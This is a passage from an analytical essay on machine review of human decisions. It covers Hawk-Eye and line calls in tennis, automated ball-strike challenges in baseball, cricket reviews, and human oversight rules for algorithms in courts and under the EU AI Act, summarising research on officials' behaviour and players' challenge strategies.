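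Collins concludes that technology should restore visible justice. He cares much more about whether people can see that a decision was fair than about accuracy to the millimetre. The umpire's decision should be overturned if a replay makes a mistake plain to viewers, but it should stand if the evidence leaves real doubt.

His principle handles the Villa Park failure well. Viewers could see the goalkeeper carry the ball over the line, so the replay should have prevailed over a watch that gave no signal. The principle would also have spared Herfel his predicament, since the ball mark gave nobody watching a reason to reverse the original call.

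Collins's approach does less well on errors that nobody can see. On the bell curve used earlier, a ball that Hawk-Eye measures as 5 mm out has an 87% chance of being out. No viewer can confirm that from an ordinary replay, so Collins would leave an "in" call alone, and the player would usually lose a point that using Hawk-Eye could have saved. The Korean results show that such errors can also form a pattern. An umpire's chance of calling a strike on the same close pitch differed by nearly 13 percentage points depending on the count. No spectator could detect this from one pitch, and measuring it took hundreds of thousands of calls.

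Which mistakes are visible also depends on the broadcaster's equipment. A better slow-motion camera would reduce an umpire's authority even if the umpire and the rules stayed the same. Collins explains convincingly why spectators stopped accepting obvious mistakes, but as a rule for close calls, his principle gives too much weight to what television happens to show and too little to the player the decision goes against.

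### Overrides outside sport

Sports rules on automated judgments mostly set out when a machine may overrule a person. In courts and public agencies, the law usually leaves the decision with a person, who may set the machine's output aside.

One approach is to make that person explain. Under New Jersey's bail reform, in force since 2017, a judge who orders release on terms contrary to the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the release document. A recorded reason lets others check whether the judge knew something that the score left out. For example, the defendant's recent admission to hospital for treatment may be new information, while a long record is probably already part of the score.

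But if judges have to explain their decisions only when they depart from the score, agreeing with it takes less work than rejecting it, which gives a busy judge a reason to follow it even when it is wrong. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases would produce the same kind of record without making either decision easier.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

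Article 14 does not yet apply. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, which include certain systems for police and courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

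People can know about a bias and still be unable to resist it. Ben Green makes this objection to oversight rules in general in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that the research gives little reason to think people can do what the policies require, such as spotting wrong outputs. An oversight rule can then do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifting the blame for its errors to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

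Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that people can be useful without catching subtle errors, since a chair umpire can still notice a missed call on a ball 30 cm out. This argument is weaker in court, because a badly wrong risk score usually looks like any other score. A judge might notice that a score was based on someone else's criminal record, but would rarely see that the formula gave too much weight to the defendant's own record.

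A defendant may also have a claim to be heard by someone who can change the outcome and answer for it, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good argument for keeping a judge, but it doesn't support the idea Green attacks, that the judge makes the score safe.

The hardest objection for Green to answer is that if an agency can't prove its oversight works and has to abandon the algorithm, the decision goes back to unaided people, whose errors may be worse. His test therefore needs to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. That comparison is possible in baseball because a camera measures where each pitch went. A court has no such measurement for the defendants it detains, so an agency could fail Green's test because its oversight is bad or only because nobody can tell whether it works.

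## How officials change their calls when a machine can overturn them

Officials who know that a machine can publicly overturn their calls might concentrate harder, relax because it will catch their mistakes, or favour whichever call is less awkward to get wrong. Studies of tennis officials and baseball umpires suggest that the third response is the main one. In both sports, officials shifted their criterion, the point at which they switch from one call to the other. There is much less evidence that review helped them see more accurately.

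### Recovering the first call in tennis

Almog and colleagues can compare officials with and without review because their Hawk-Eye data begin before players could use the system to challenge calls. The data cover 698 men's matches played between 2005 and 2008, with 109 from seven tournaments without review and 589 from 28 tournaments with it. They left out clay courts, where umpires could already inspect ball marks and change a call.

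The researchers inferred the officials' calls from the course of play. They counted a wrong "in" if a rally continued after a ball landed out, or if a player hit a ball out and still won the point. They counted a wrong "out" if the last player to hit the ball lost the point even though every ball had landed in, or if a player hit a second serve after a good first serve. In matches with review, they first had to undo the successful challenges, because a corrected mistake would otherwise look like a correct call.

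To check that they had matched challenges to the right points, the researchers watched video of 43 matches containing 144 challenges. Their program had matched 143 of these, 136 of them to the correct point. In the full data it matched 2,038 of 2,108 challenges. Each successful challenge it missed is a mistake that wasn't counted, so the data slightly understate the errors of officials who worked with review.

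### A lean towards "in"

Without review, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside a line. With review, this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, after adjustments for the ball's speed and exact location, the score, the round and the level of the tournament. On balls that landed up to 20 mm inside a line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Across both groups, officials called 49.0% of balls "in" with review, up from 42.8% without it, so their earlier tendency to favour "out" almost disappeared.

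The evidence for an overall shift is stronger than that for either of these changes alone. The 8.6-point rise narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052, meaning chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 5% of the time). The 4.1-point fall could easily be chance (p = 0.256), but wrong "out" calls fell further, by 7.7 points, on balls 20 to 40 mm inside the line. The rise just outside the line exceeds the average change in the two strips just inside it by a statistically significant 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

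Almost all the matches without review were also played earlier, and more of them came from top-tier tournaments. Comparing each tournament with itself is a tougher test, but only six events appear in the data both with and without review. Among these, the gap shrinks to 10.2 points and is no longer significant (p = 0.152). It stays between 7.7 and 12.5 points whichever event the researchers leave out, so the direction is consistent, but the result could still be due to chance. A leading tennis official of the time told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that their training and assessment had not changed.

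The rules for correcting mistakes give tennis officials a reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball "in" to wrongly calling it "out". When a review shows that a ball called "in" was really out, the player who challenged normally wins the point. A wrong "out" is harder to correct because it stops a rally that should have continued. After the reversal, the chair umpire must judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, then award the point or order a replay. The players can argue about that ruling too.

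### Did officials become more accurate?

In the tennis study, officials' first calls on balls within 100 mm of a line were wrong 13.6% of the time without review and 1.1 percentage points less often with it. Many accounts report this as an 8% cut in errors, but the fall is not statistically significant once the researchers control for differences between the calls and matches. The standard error is 0.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.7 points to a rise of about half a point. Lee and colleagues still cite a 2024 version of the study as showing fewer errors overall.

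The same estimate suggests that officials did not become much more careless. If they had started relying on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes, their first calls should have become worse, but the data are consistent with at most a small decline on average.

One group of calls got worse, which can't be seen in the average. On serves landing within 20 mm of a line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. On other shots landing within 100 mm of a line, it fell by 2.3 points, but that result is borderline significant (standard error 1.2).

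Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, includes an explanation from Daniel Martin, one of the researchers. A judge knows roughly when and where a serve will land, so judging serves is a more focused task than watching a line during a rally. Martin therefore thinks review changed how officials decided on serves and how much attention they paid to other shots. This is plausible, since an official already concentrating on a serve has little extra attention to give, but the study did not measure attention.

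Martin also said that final decisions became far better, and the data support this claim more clearly. Within 100 mm of a line, about 13.9% of calls were wrong without review, and about 9.0% were wrong with it, after players had made their challenges.

### When review is worth its price

A tournament organiser deciding whether to buy a review system might take the officials' current mistakes and work out how many the system would correct. Almog and colleagues show why this can give the wrong answer, since officials may make different mistakes once the system is there. Per 100 calls within 100 mm of a line, their figures are:

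| | Without review | With review, if officials called as before | With review, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "in" first calls | 5.61 | 5.61 | 6.19 |
| Wrong "out" first calls | 8.28 | 8.28 | 6.27 |
| Mistakes corrected | 0 | 3.68 | 3.45 |
| Mistakes left standing | 13.88 | 10.20 | 9.02 |

The saving per call from review, before paying for the system, is

$$B = \sum_j \Big( E_j^0\, w_j - E_j^1 \big[ (1-\eta_j)\, w_j + \eta_j\, k_j \big] \Big)$$

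where *j* stands for each type of mistake, wrong "in" and wrong "out". *E*<sup>0</sup> is the share of calls that officials get wrong without review and *E*<sup>1</sup> the share they first get wrong with it. η is the fraction of those mistakes that review corrects, *w* is the harm from a mistake that stands, and *k* is the cost of putting a corrected one right. An organiser who assumes that officials will not change uses *E*<sup>0</sup> in both places.

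Review is worth buying if *B* exceeds its cost per call. The researchers use a 2007 price of $50,000 per court per week and assume 625 close calls in that time, so review costs $80 per call. If both types of mistake are equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, review pays for itself when an uncorrected mistake does at least $1,645 of harm. An organiser who ignored how officials respond to review would calculate a threshold of $2,174, and might turn down a system worth buying.

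The simpler calculation can also make the system look better than it is. If a wrong "in" does ten times as much harm as a wrong "out", the extra wrong "in" calls outweigh the wrong "out" calls that officials avoid. The system is then worth its cost only if each wrong "out" does more than $435 of harm, instead of the $386 given by the simpler calculation. If a wrong "out" does $400 of harm and a wrong "in" does $4,000, the simpler calculation would recommend a system that costs more than it saves.

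Correcting a mistake may also cost as much as leaving it. Review can then be worth its cost only if it improves officials' first calls, and the threshold is $5,650.

All these thresholds assume that review caused the raw fall in first-call mistakes, about 1.4 per 100 calls, but the adjusted fall is not statistically significant. If the fall is due to chance, the $5,650 threshold has no basis and most or all of the gap between $1,645 and $2,174 disappears. Even then, an organiser still needs to consider which mistakes officials will make after the system arrives.

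### A smaller strike zone in baseball

Lee and colleagues use 4,114,256 pitches at which the batter did not swing to compare Major League Baseball's first season with challenges, up to 24 August 2026, to the previous 11 seasons. For each edge of the strike zone, they estimate α, the distance from the edge out to the umpires' own boundary, and σ, the width of the region around that boundary where umpires' calls are inconsistent.

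To estimate these numbers, the researchers use 842,456 pitches that were within three inches of one edge and well away from the corners, where a second edge might affect the call. Where a challenge reversed a call, they restore the umpire's original one. They also calculate where each older pitch crossed the middle of home plate, because the 2026 system measures pitches there and the earlier data gives their location at the front.

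Umpires had been changing their calls for years, so the researchers projected the 2015–2025 trend forward and checked whether 2026 departed from it. The umpires' boundary departed from the trend at the bottom, inside and outside edges, where it moved inward, towards the automated zone. The top edge stayed within the range that the trend predicted, as did σ at every edge.

The inward move shows up in the mistakes. This table gives error rates for pitches close to an edge, judged against the automated zone:

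| Pitch type | Outside the zone, called a strike: 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside the zone, called a ball: 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Sinker | 43.7% | 25.6% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
| Cutter | 44.1% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Slider | 45.1% | 27.8% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

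Wrongly called strikes fell by between 33% and 51%, depending on the type of pitch. An umpire who only moves the boundary inward should also end up with more wrongly called balls. These did rise by 36% for changeups, but they barely changed for most other pitches, probably because umpires' calls had also become sharper. For four-seam fastballs, σ was 0.82 inches in 2026, compared with an average of 1.00 over the previous 11 seasons. That improvement was in line with the earlier trend, so some of the fall in wrongly called strikes would probably have happened without challenges.

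The study's biggest difficulty is that review and a new definition of the strike zone arrived together. An umpire who learned the new zone and ignored challenges would also have moved the boundary inward. The researchers adjust for changes in the official zone, but they have no umpires who got only one of the two changes to compare. Many of the older "mistakes" in the table were also departures from a zone that nobody had yet told umpires to call. The tennis study has far fewer calls, but its advantage is that the lines on the court did not move.

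American umpires still change the strike zone with the count, as they did before a machine could overturn their calls. In *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, Etan Green and David Daniels analysed more than a million pitches from 2009 to 2011 and found that umpires called a smaller zone when the batter had two strikes and a larger one when he had three balls. In the corners of the zone, two strikes cut the chance of a strike call by up to 19 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026, with the largest zone at three balls and no strikes and the smallest at no balls and two strikes. The pattern essentially vanished in Korea, where the machine makes every call. American umpires had also tended to give established star batters a smaller zone than other batters, but that difference shrank in 2026.

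### What happens after a reversal

Both studies also follow officials after a reversal. In baseball, when a challenge turned a ball into a strike, umpires called a larger strike zone at that pitch's edge for the rest of the game than in games where the machine upheld the call (p = 0.014). When a challenge turned a strike into a ball, their boundary seemed to move inward, but this could be chance (p = 0.145). The other three edges showed no clear movement. Lee and colleagues detected neither adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, before any new reversal, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect.

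Tennis officials also appeared to avoid repeating the mistake that Hawk-Eye had just corrected. They called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and fewer after it reversed an "in" call. In Almog and colleagues' simplest model, each reversed "out" moved later calls by 8.9 points more than each reversed "in" did (p = 0.032). The difference is less certain in their more flexible models.

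These results may exaggerate how much officials adjust. A call is reversed only if it was wrong, so the calls up to and including the first reversal always include at least one mistake. Suppose an official gets one close call in three wrong and never reacts to reversals. If the first reversal comes on the third close ball, then on average roughly half the calls up to that point will have been wrong, but only a third of the later ones will be, so the official will seem to have improved. Comparing reversed calls with upheld ones does not solve this, because the upheld calls were correct. The problem is worst when there are few calls to compare, and the tennis data have only about five balls per match within 20 mm of a line.

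Neither team reports excluding the reversed call from its comparison. Lee and colleagues' next-game test avoids this problem because the reversed call came in an earlier game, but the adjustment disappears in that test. Umpires may forget the correction overnight, as the researchers' results suggest, or they may never have adjusted as much as it seemed.

### Learning, fear or calculation

Three explanations for why officials changed their calls have some support. They may learn from reversals where they go wrong, fear public correction, or adapt to the chance that a player will ask for a review.

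Some of the tennis evidence is consistent with officials learning where the line is. Without review, they called too many close balls out, and with review most of that bias disappeared. The change was also gradual. The share of close balls called in had been falling by about 0.6 percentage points a month before review, and rose at about the same rate afterwards. But officials who have learned where the line is should make fewer mistakes near it, and on the closest serves they made more. Baseball umpires had a new strike zone to learn, which is the simplest explanation for why their calls moved inward.

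The chance of being caught doesn't by itself explain why tennis officials shifted toward calling balls in. Review caught 34% of wrong "in" calls but only 22% of wrong "out" calls, so an official who wanted only to avoid reversals would have called more balls out. For an official who has no idea where the ball landed, calling it in makes sense only if having an "out" reversed is at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as having an "in" reversed. It could well be, because a wrong "out" call leads to an extra ruling.

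The baseball figures support the same conclusion. When a call was wrong by one to three inches, fielding teams challenged 31% to 65% of pitches wrongly called balls, while batting teams challenged 19% to 30% of pitches wrongly called strikes. An umpire trying to avoid challenges would therefore have called more strikes, but umpires called a smaller strike zone.

Within a game, however, umpires do seem to notice who can challenge them. *Avoiding Being Caught* (2026), a working paper by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, studies unequal pressure from challenges, which could arise when one team has used up its challenges and the other has not. As Almog and colleagues summarise it, such pressure can shift the point at which an umpire calls a strike. The new strike zone cannot explain this shift, because its definition does not change during a game.

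Fear of public reversal is harder to test. Archsmith, who studied baseball umpires before challenges existed, found that they were more accurate when more was at stake. He told the University of Maryland that he thought they disliked being in the spotlight. In tennis, though, the lean towards calling balls "in" appeared stronger in the early rounds than from the quarter-finals on, when more people are usually watching. This could be because better officials tend to work the late rounds, and the researchers did not formally test the difference. Television replays were also exposing officials' mistakes before review began in 2006. Review added an immediate reversal and sometimes a second ruling, and the tennis data cannot show whether officials wanted to avoid embarrassment or just another argument.

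Officials' own statements do not settle whether the risk of being overturned changes their calls. The NBA referees who spoke to Defector welcomed technology that corrects their errors, but someone can sincerely welcome correction and still tend to avoid the calls most likely to cause trouble. Lars Graf, a senior tennis official, explained keeping Hawk-Eye off clay courts by saying it might not agree with the mark that the umpire was pointing at. That suggests officials worry about visible contradictions, although in his example the contradiction could cast as much doubt on the machine as on the umpire.

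The tennis officials seem to have changed their calls according to how awkward each kind of reversal would be. The baseball umpires seem mostly to have adopted the new strike zone, with smaller adjustments in response to pressure from each team.

### Skill after the machine is taken away

Officials whose calls can be reviewed stay in practice because they still make every first call, but umpires who only announce a machine's calls might lose some of their skill. In *Essays on Human Capital*, Sungwoo Cho (2024) studied American minor-league umpires who heard the machine's ball-strike calls through an earpiece and later went back to calling pitches themselves. Because the machine arrived in one league in 2021 and another in 2022, and umpires moved between leagues, Cho could compare changes in accuracy between umpires who had used it and umpires who never had, using data from more than 62,000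 games.

Umpires' accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points with the machine's help. After they lost it, their accuracy was 2.0 points lower than before they had ever used it, and 3.7 points lower on difficult pitches. A 2.0-point drop is about the gap between a typical umpire and one in the bottom 5%. Accuracy was down 3.6 points in the first game after a full season with the machine, and was still down about 1.0 point by the end of the following season.

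The best umpires lost the most, 4.7 points, while the weaker ones lost 0.9, which was not statistically significant. Luck may explain some of that difference, because umpires who look best in one period have often also been lucky, and would tend to look more ordinary later even without the machine.

Lack of practice explains only part of the loss. After the pandemic cancelled the 2020 minor-league season, its umpires were about 0.8 points less accurate in their first month back, relative to major-league umpires, who had worked a short season. Cho suggests that umpires who expect a machine to help them have less reason to keep up their skills.

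Two other things may have biased his estimates. In parks without advanced cameras, people plotted the pitches by hand. If they tended to plot a doubtful pitch where the umpire's call implied it had gone, an umpire who moved to a park with better cameras would seem to get worse. From July 2021, games with the machine used a wider and shorter strike zone, and umpires may have kept calling that zone once they no longer had the machine.

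Data from the 2023 season in the top minor leagues address the first difficulty. Cameras tracked every pitch, and umpires had the machine from Tuesday to Thursday but not from Friday to Sunday. Because umpires rotated, the number of games each one worked with the machine was close to random. After one game with it, an umpire's unaided accuracy fell by about 0.3 points, a drop that was only marginally significant. It fell by 1.2 points after two consecutive games with the machine and by 1.0 after three.

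Umpires' work at first base gives some evidence on the second difficulty, because deciding whether a runner is safe doesn't involve the strike zone. When umpires who had used the machine worked at first base, teams requested 44% more replay reviews, or about 0.1 more per game. The whole increase came from calls that replay officials overturned.

These losses followed full automation, so they are not an argument against letting players challenge calls. They are more worrying for tennis tournaments without line judges, where the chair umpire calls lines only when the system fails and has little chance to practise.

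## How well players decide when to challenge

Under a challenge system, the machine corrects an umpire's mistake only if a player challenges the call. In baseball, a player has about two seconds to judge whether the umpire is wrong and whether the call matters enough to risk losing a challenge the team may need later.

### When a challenge is worth the risk

Call the chance of an overturn *q*, the gain from an overturn *G*, and the future value of the challenge at risk *L*. A team that wins a challenge keeps it, so the expected gain is *qG* and the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*L*. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, turn this comparison into a rule for baseball. A player should challenge if

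$$qG > (1-q)L \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad q > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The second form resembles the radiologist's threshold for trusting a "clear" scan. If *G* is much larger than *L*, a player should challenge even when the umpire is probably right.

The researchers measure *G* and *L* in runs. They used data from three earlier seasons to estimate how many more runs a team can expect to score before the inning ends, for each of 288 combinations of runners, outs and count. *G* is the difference in expected runs between a ball and a strike.

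They work through two calls from 2026, both in the first inning with two outs and two challenges left. Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals had runners on first and second and a count of three balls and two strikes when he took a called third strike, which ended the inning. A ball would have loaded the bases. Marte did not challenge, although the pitch was outside the zone according to the tracking data. Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds challenged a first-pitch strike with nobody on base and won.

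| | Marte | Lowe |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an overturn (*G*) | 0.782 runs | 0.032 runs |
| Cost of losing the challenge (*L*) | 0.090 runs | 0.085 runs |
| Chance of an overturn needed | 10.3% | 72.6% |
| What the player did | Let the call stand | Challenged and won |

Marte's pitch missed the zone by 2.43 inches. Even if he saw it exactly there, his chance of an overturn in the model is only 39.2%, because batters typically misjudge location by 2.9 inches in the model and most called strikes really are strikes. A called strike can therefore look more than two inches outside to the batter and still probably be a strike. But at 39.2%, a challenge is worth making as long as *L* is below about 0.50 runs, and Marte's *L* was less than a fifth of that.

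Lowe's success does not prove that he chose well. He needed to be about 73% sure, and a batter in the model would have been that sure less than 1% of the time on such a pitch, though Lowe may have had an unusually good look at it.

*L* is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate because it depends on calls the umpire has not made yet. The researchers used 1,442 games from the first half of the season to estimate the opportunities a team can expect at each stage of a game. They then calculated the value, at each stage, of holding two challenges, one or none, assuming the team uses them well from then on. *L* is the difference in value between holding the current number of challenges and holding one fewer.

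With 0.10 runs at stake and no outs in the first inning, a home batter needs to be about 47% sure the call was wrong for a challenge to be worthwhile if his team has two challenges left, and 61% sure if it has one. Those thresholds imply that the first challenge a team loses is worth about 0.09 runs and the second about 0.16. Both values shrink as the game goes on. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), an article on MLB's website about the 2025 season in Triple-A, the top minor league, describes an extreme case in which Erick Brito challenged a strike that was eight inches inside the nearest edge of the zone. He had a full count and his team was four runs down in the ninth inning, so he had almost nothing to lose by challenging.

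### How much better players could do

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues then applied their rule, unchanged, to 983 later games. They included the calls that players let stand, using the tracking data to work out which of them the machine would have reversed. For comparison, they also calculated what a player who knew exactly where each pitch went would achieve.

| Per game, both teams | Players' decisions | The rule | Perfect knowledge |
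|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 | – |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% | 100% |
| Runs recovered by batting teams | 0.181 | 0.243 | 0.700 |
| Runs recovered by fielding teams | 0.271 | 0.293 | 0.648 |
| Total runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 | 1.347 |

The rule recovers 18.5% more runs than the players did, a gain of 0.084 runs per game (95% interval 0.065 to 0.103). Under the rule, failed challenges rise from about 2.1 to 3.5 per game, while successful ones rise only from 2.5 to 2.7. Roughly three-fifths of the improvement comes from correcting calls that matter more, and the rest from correcting more calls. The improvement amounts to less than seven runs per team over a 162-game season.

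The players gained 0.895 fewer runs than they would have with perfect knowledge, and the rule closes only about 9% of that gap. It changes how sure players must be before they challenge, but doesn't improve their ability to tell balls from strikes. If the model is right, players can close most of the gap only by judging more precisely where a pitch went.

The model estimates this precision from players' challenges. If players judge location well, they should rarely challenge correct calls and often challenge clearly wrong ones, so the chance of a challenge should rise steeply with the size of the umpire's error. The rise was gradual, especially for batters, which implies typical errors in judging location of 2.9 inches for the batting side and 1.8 inches for the fielding side. A batter who sees perfectly but hesitates at random would produce the same pattern. The researchers show that the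 rule recovers the same value in both cases, provided the hesitation continues. The difference would still matter to coaches, because practice at judging pitches would not stop a player from hesitating.

Other assumptions could push the estimate in either direction. The model assumes that every batter judges every pitch with the same precision, whereas a real batter may know that he saw one pitch clearly and another poorly. A rule that used this knowledge could do better. But players would have to change their threshold with the count, the runners and the inning, all within two seconds, and those who could follow the rule only roughly would gain less. The researchers also keep the recorded pitches fixed, although an overturned call would have changed what happened next, and they count a run in a 10–0 game as much as a run in a tied one. Their interval reflects variation between games but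 leaves out uncertainty in the fitted model.

### Why a high success rate can mislead

A player who challenges only when he is certain can achieve a near-perfect success rate, but he leaves most of the umpire's mistakes in place. Freddie Freeman had the best rate of the Los Angeles Dodgers' regular players, 71%, but challenged only seven pitches all season, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026). KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay came to bat 686 times without challenging at all.

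Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, offers a better measure. It counts the runs a player could have gained from every wrong call against him while his team still had a challenge, and gives the share he gained by challenging. Jonah Heim, its best catcher of 2026, gained 14.2 of a possible 26.8 runs, or 53%, against a catchers' average of 40%. A catcher who challenged every pitch would also score well until his team ran out of challenges, so the site separately reports the runs lost through failed challenges. Both figures are needed to judge a player, as with correct acceptance and correct rejection. Heim lost 1.19 runs through failed challenges.

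Some teams had similar success rates but very different results. The Los Angeles Angels won 53.7% of their challenges and the Dodgers 54.5%, yet Baseball Savant puts the Angels at a gain of 14 runs and the Dodgers at a loss of 8.5. These totals may subtract what opponents gained, so they too are an imperfect measure of a team's judgment.

During the playoffs, the Dodgers' manager, Dave Roberts, barred the outfielder Andy Pages from challenging. Pages had won 11 of 25 challenges in the regular season, or 44%, while batters across the league won 49%. That is weak evidence that Pages was worse than other batters, because a batter with a true success rate of 49% would win 11 or fewer out of 25 nearly four times in ten. Roberts may have had better evidence, such as how far off Pages's failed challenges were. In June, Pages had used the team's last challenge on a clear strike, moments before Freeman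 wanted one.

Managers can easily see a failed challenge, while a wrong call that nobody challenges looks like the umpire's fault. If managers punish only failed challenges, players will wait to challenge until they are more certain than is best for the team. This could explain why Pipping-Gamón and colleagues found that players were too cautious, but nobody has tested it.

The rule also predicts that success rates should fall when more is at stake or when little of the game remains, and they do. Players won 61% of challenges in the first three innings and 40% in the ninth, according to KSL. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* shows that, up to June, batters won 51.2% of challenges on the first pitch of a turn at bat and 36.6% on full counts. Part of that drop comes from the umpires, who call a smaller zone when the batter has two strikes, so fewer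 called third strikes are wrong.

Players seem to respond less to how many challenges they have left. They should be surer before risking their last one, at least early in the game. But in Baseball Reference's figures for the second to seventh innings, teams won 56% of challenges when they had two left and 57% when they had one. Lee and colleagues found that teams with one challenge left used it almost as readily as teams with two, except when an overturn looked likely. Teams may reach their last challenge later in an inning or game, when losing it matters less, which weakens the evidence that they are making a mistake.

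### Who has the best view

Lee and colleagues analysed 146,725 called pitches on which the side entitled to challenge still had a challenge left. Players challenged 7,381 of them, or 5.03%. Most calls are correct, so this low share does not show that players are too cautious. Players, especially batters, also let many calls stand that were wrong by one to three inches, which is better evidence of excessive caution.

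The researchers compared two ways of predicting whether the machine would overturn a call, one based on the pitch's exact position relative to the zone and the other based only on information that players had when they decided. Over the middle range of predictions, the share of calls that players challenged varied by about six percentage points with the first prediction and by about 21 with the second. Players' choices were therefore much more closely related to what they could observe than to the pitch's exact position.

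Some of that difference may come from the method. Exact position settles almost every call, so pitches with a middling chance of an overturn in the first prediction probably lay within a fraction of an inch of the edge, where no player could tell them apart. The comparison confirms that players lack the cameras' information, but it doesn't show how well they use what they have.

Over the full 2026 regular season, players made 10,557 challenges and the machine overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Pitchers made only 182 challenges, partly because some managers had told them not to. Even with so few, the gap between their success rate and that of batters is larger than chance would usually produce.

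The Los Angeles Times attributes these differences to each player's view of the pitch. A catcher crouches still behind the plate and sees nearly what the umpire sees. A batter watches from the side, and a pitcher's head is moving as he throws. This is consistent with Pipping-Gamón and colleagues, who estimated larger errors for batters than for fielders.

Batters also have more reason than catchers to risk a doubtful challenge. A called third strike ends a batter's turn and counts against him personally, whereas a walk hurts the catcher much less. In Triple-A in 2025, batters challenged 20% of eligible pitches when they had two strikes, compared with 4.8% overall. They won 36% of their two-strike challenges and 51% of their challenges on other counts.

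Comparing the two sides on the same count removes some of this difference in motive. According to Baseball Reference, the fielding side wins 63.9% of its challenges on first pitches, and batters win 51.2%. On full counts, where both sides have much to gain, the gap narrows to 40.1% against 36.6%. So the two-strike gambles explain part of the overall gap, but fielders still do better on first pitches, when no batter is about to strike out. The most likely reason is that they have a better view, although catchers also see far more of the umpire's calls in each game and may learn his habits.

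In cricket, the batting side wins more of its reviews than the fielding side. According to ESPNcricinfo's *All teams use the DRS*, Australia's batters won 36% of their reviews in Test matches between 2009 and 2017, while its fielding side won 24%, and South Africa and England had similar gaps. A batter can usually feel whether the ball touched the bat, but the fielding captain has to guess from a distance. In both sports, the side with better evidence about what happened wins more of its challenges.

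In *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012) found that players succeeded more often when they challenged an "out" call than an "in" call. A player challenging an "out" call on their own shot is far from the bounce and has time to watch it, while a player challenging an "in" call on an opponent's shot has probably been running to reach the ball.

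### Tennis players come close to the best strategy

Abramitzky and colleagues studied 2,008 challenges from the first three years of Hawk-Eye review in men's tennis. Players won 38% of them. The researchers had no record of the calls that players let stand, so they used success rates to infer how cautious players were. Players won a smaller share of their challenges on important points, which suggests that they challenged more freely on those points. They also challenged more freely when they had less to lose from a failed challenge.

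The researchers then modeled a whole match, in which the value of a point depends on the score. They estimated that challenges raised a player's chance of winning the match by 1.55 percentage points, which was 97% of the gain from the best strategy. A more naive strategy would have achieved only 75% of that gain. Players still challenged too rarely, but this lowered their chance of winning by only about 0.05 percentage points. They could have challenged more often, since only 11% of the challenges were failures that left a player with none for the rest of the set.

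Almog and colleagues' data show that a player can use challenges almost perfectly, given what he can see from his side of the court, and still miss most of the officials' errors. The 97% therefore does not mean that players caught nearly every mistake.

Players also differ widely in how often they challenge. One top-ten player made seven challenges in 15 tournaments while another made 52, according to the University of Sussex. Opportunities to challenge vary with how many matches a player wins and how close to the lines he hits, but probably not enough to explain that gap.

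By the same kind of comparison, baseball players recovered 84% of what Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' rule would have. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one study measures the chance of winning a match and the other measures runs, and only the baseball researchers could see the unchallenged calls. If tennis players really are closer to the best strategy, a plausible reason is that they use their own challenges in their own matches, while baseball players share challenges with their teammates and answer to managers who may judge them by their failed challenges.

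Abramitzky and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why tennis players chose better than the American football coaches in an earlier study by David Romer. Football coaches' careers depend on how team owners see their decisions, so the best choice for the team can be risky for the coach. Abramitzky and colleagues also note that tennis players get constant feedback on their decisions from their own coaches and from television.

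Baseball players may need more practice. Challenges rose from 3.76 per game in March to 4.61 in September, in the direction the rule recommends. AP's *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* reports that teams made 4.8 per game in the first two rounds of the playoffs and won 59% of them. The playoff figures cover only 121 challenges, too few to show that players' judgment had improved.

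### What is known about cricket captains

Until September 2017, teams in Test cricket got a fresh supply of reviews after 80 overs (an over is six balls), so shortly before that point an unused review was about to lose most of its value. As the challenge rule predicts, teams used about a third more reviews between overs 70 and 80 than before, according to The Cricket Monthly, and nearly twice as many between overs 80 and 90. The second rise is harder to interpret, because the fielding side can also take a new ball after 80 overs, which tends to create more chances of a wicket.

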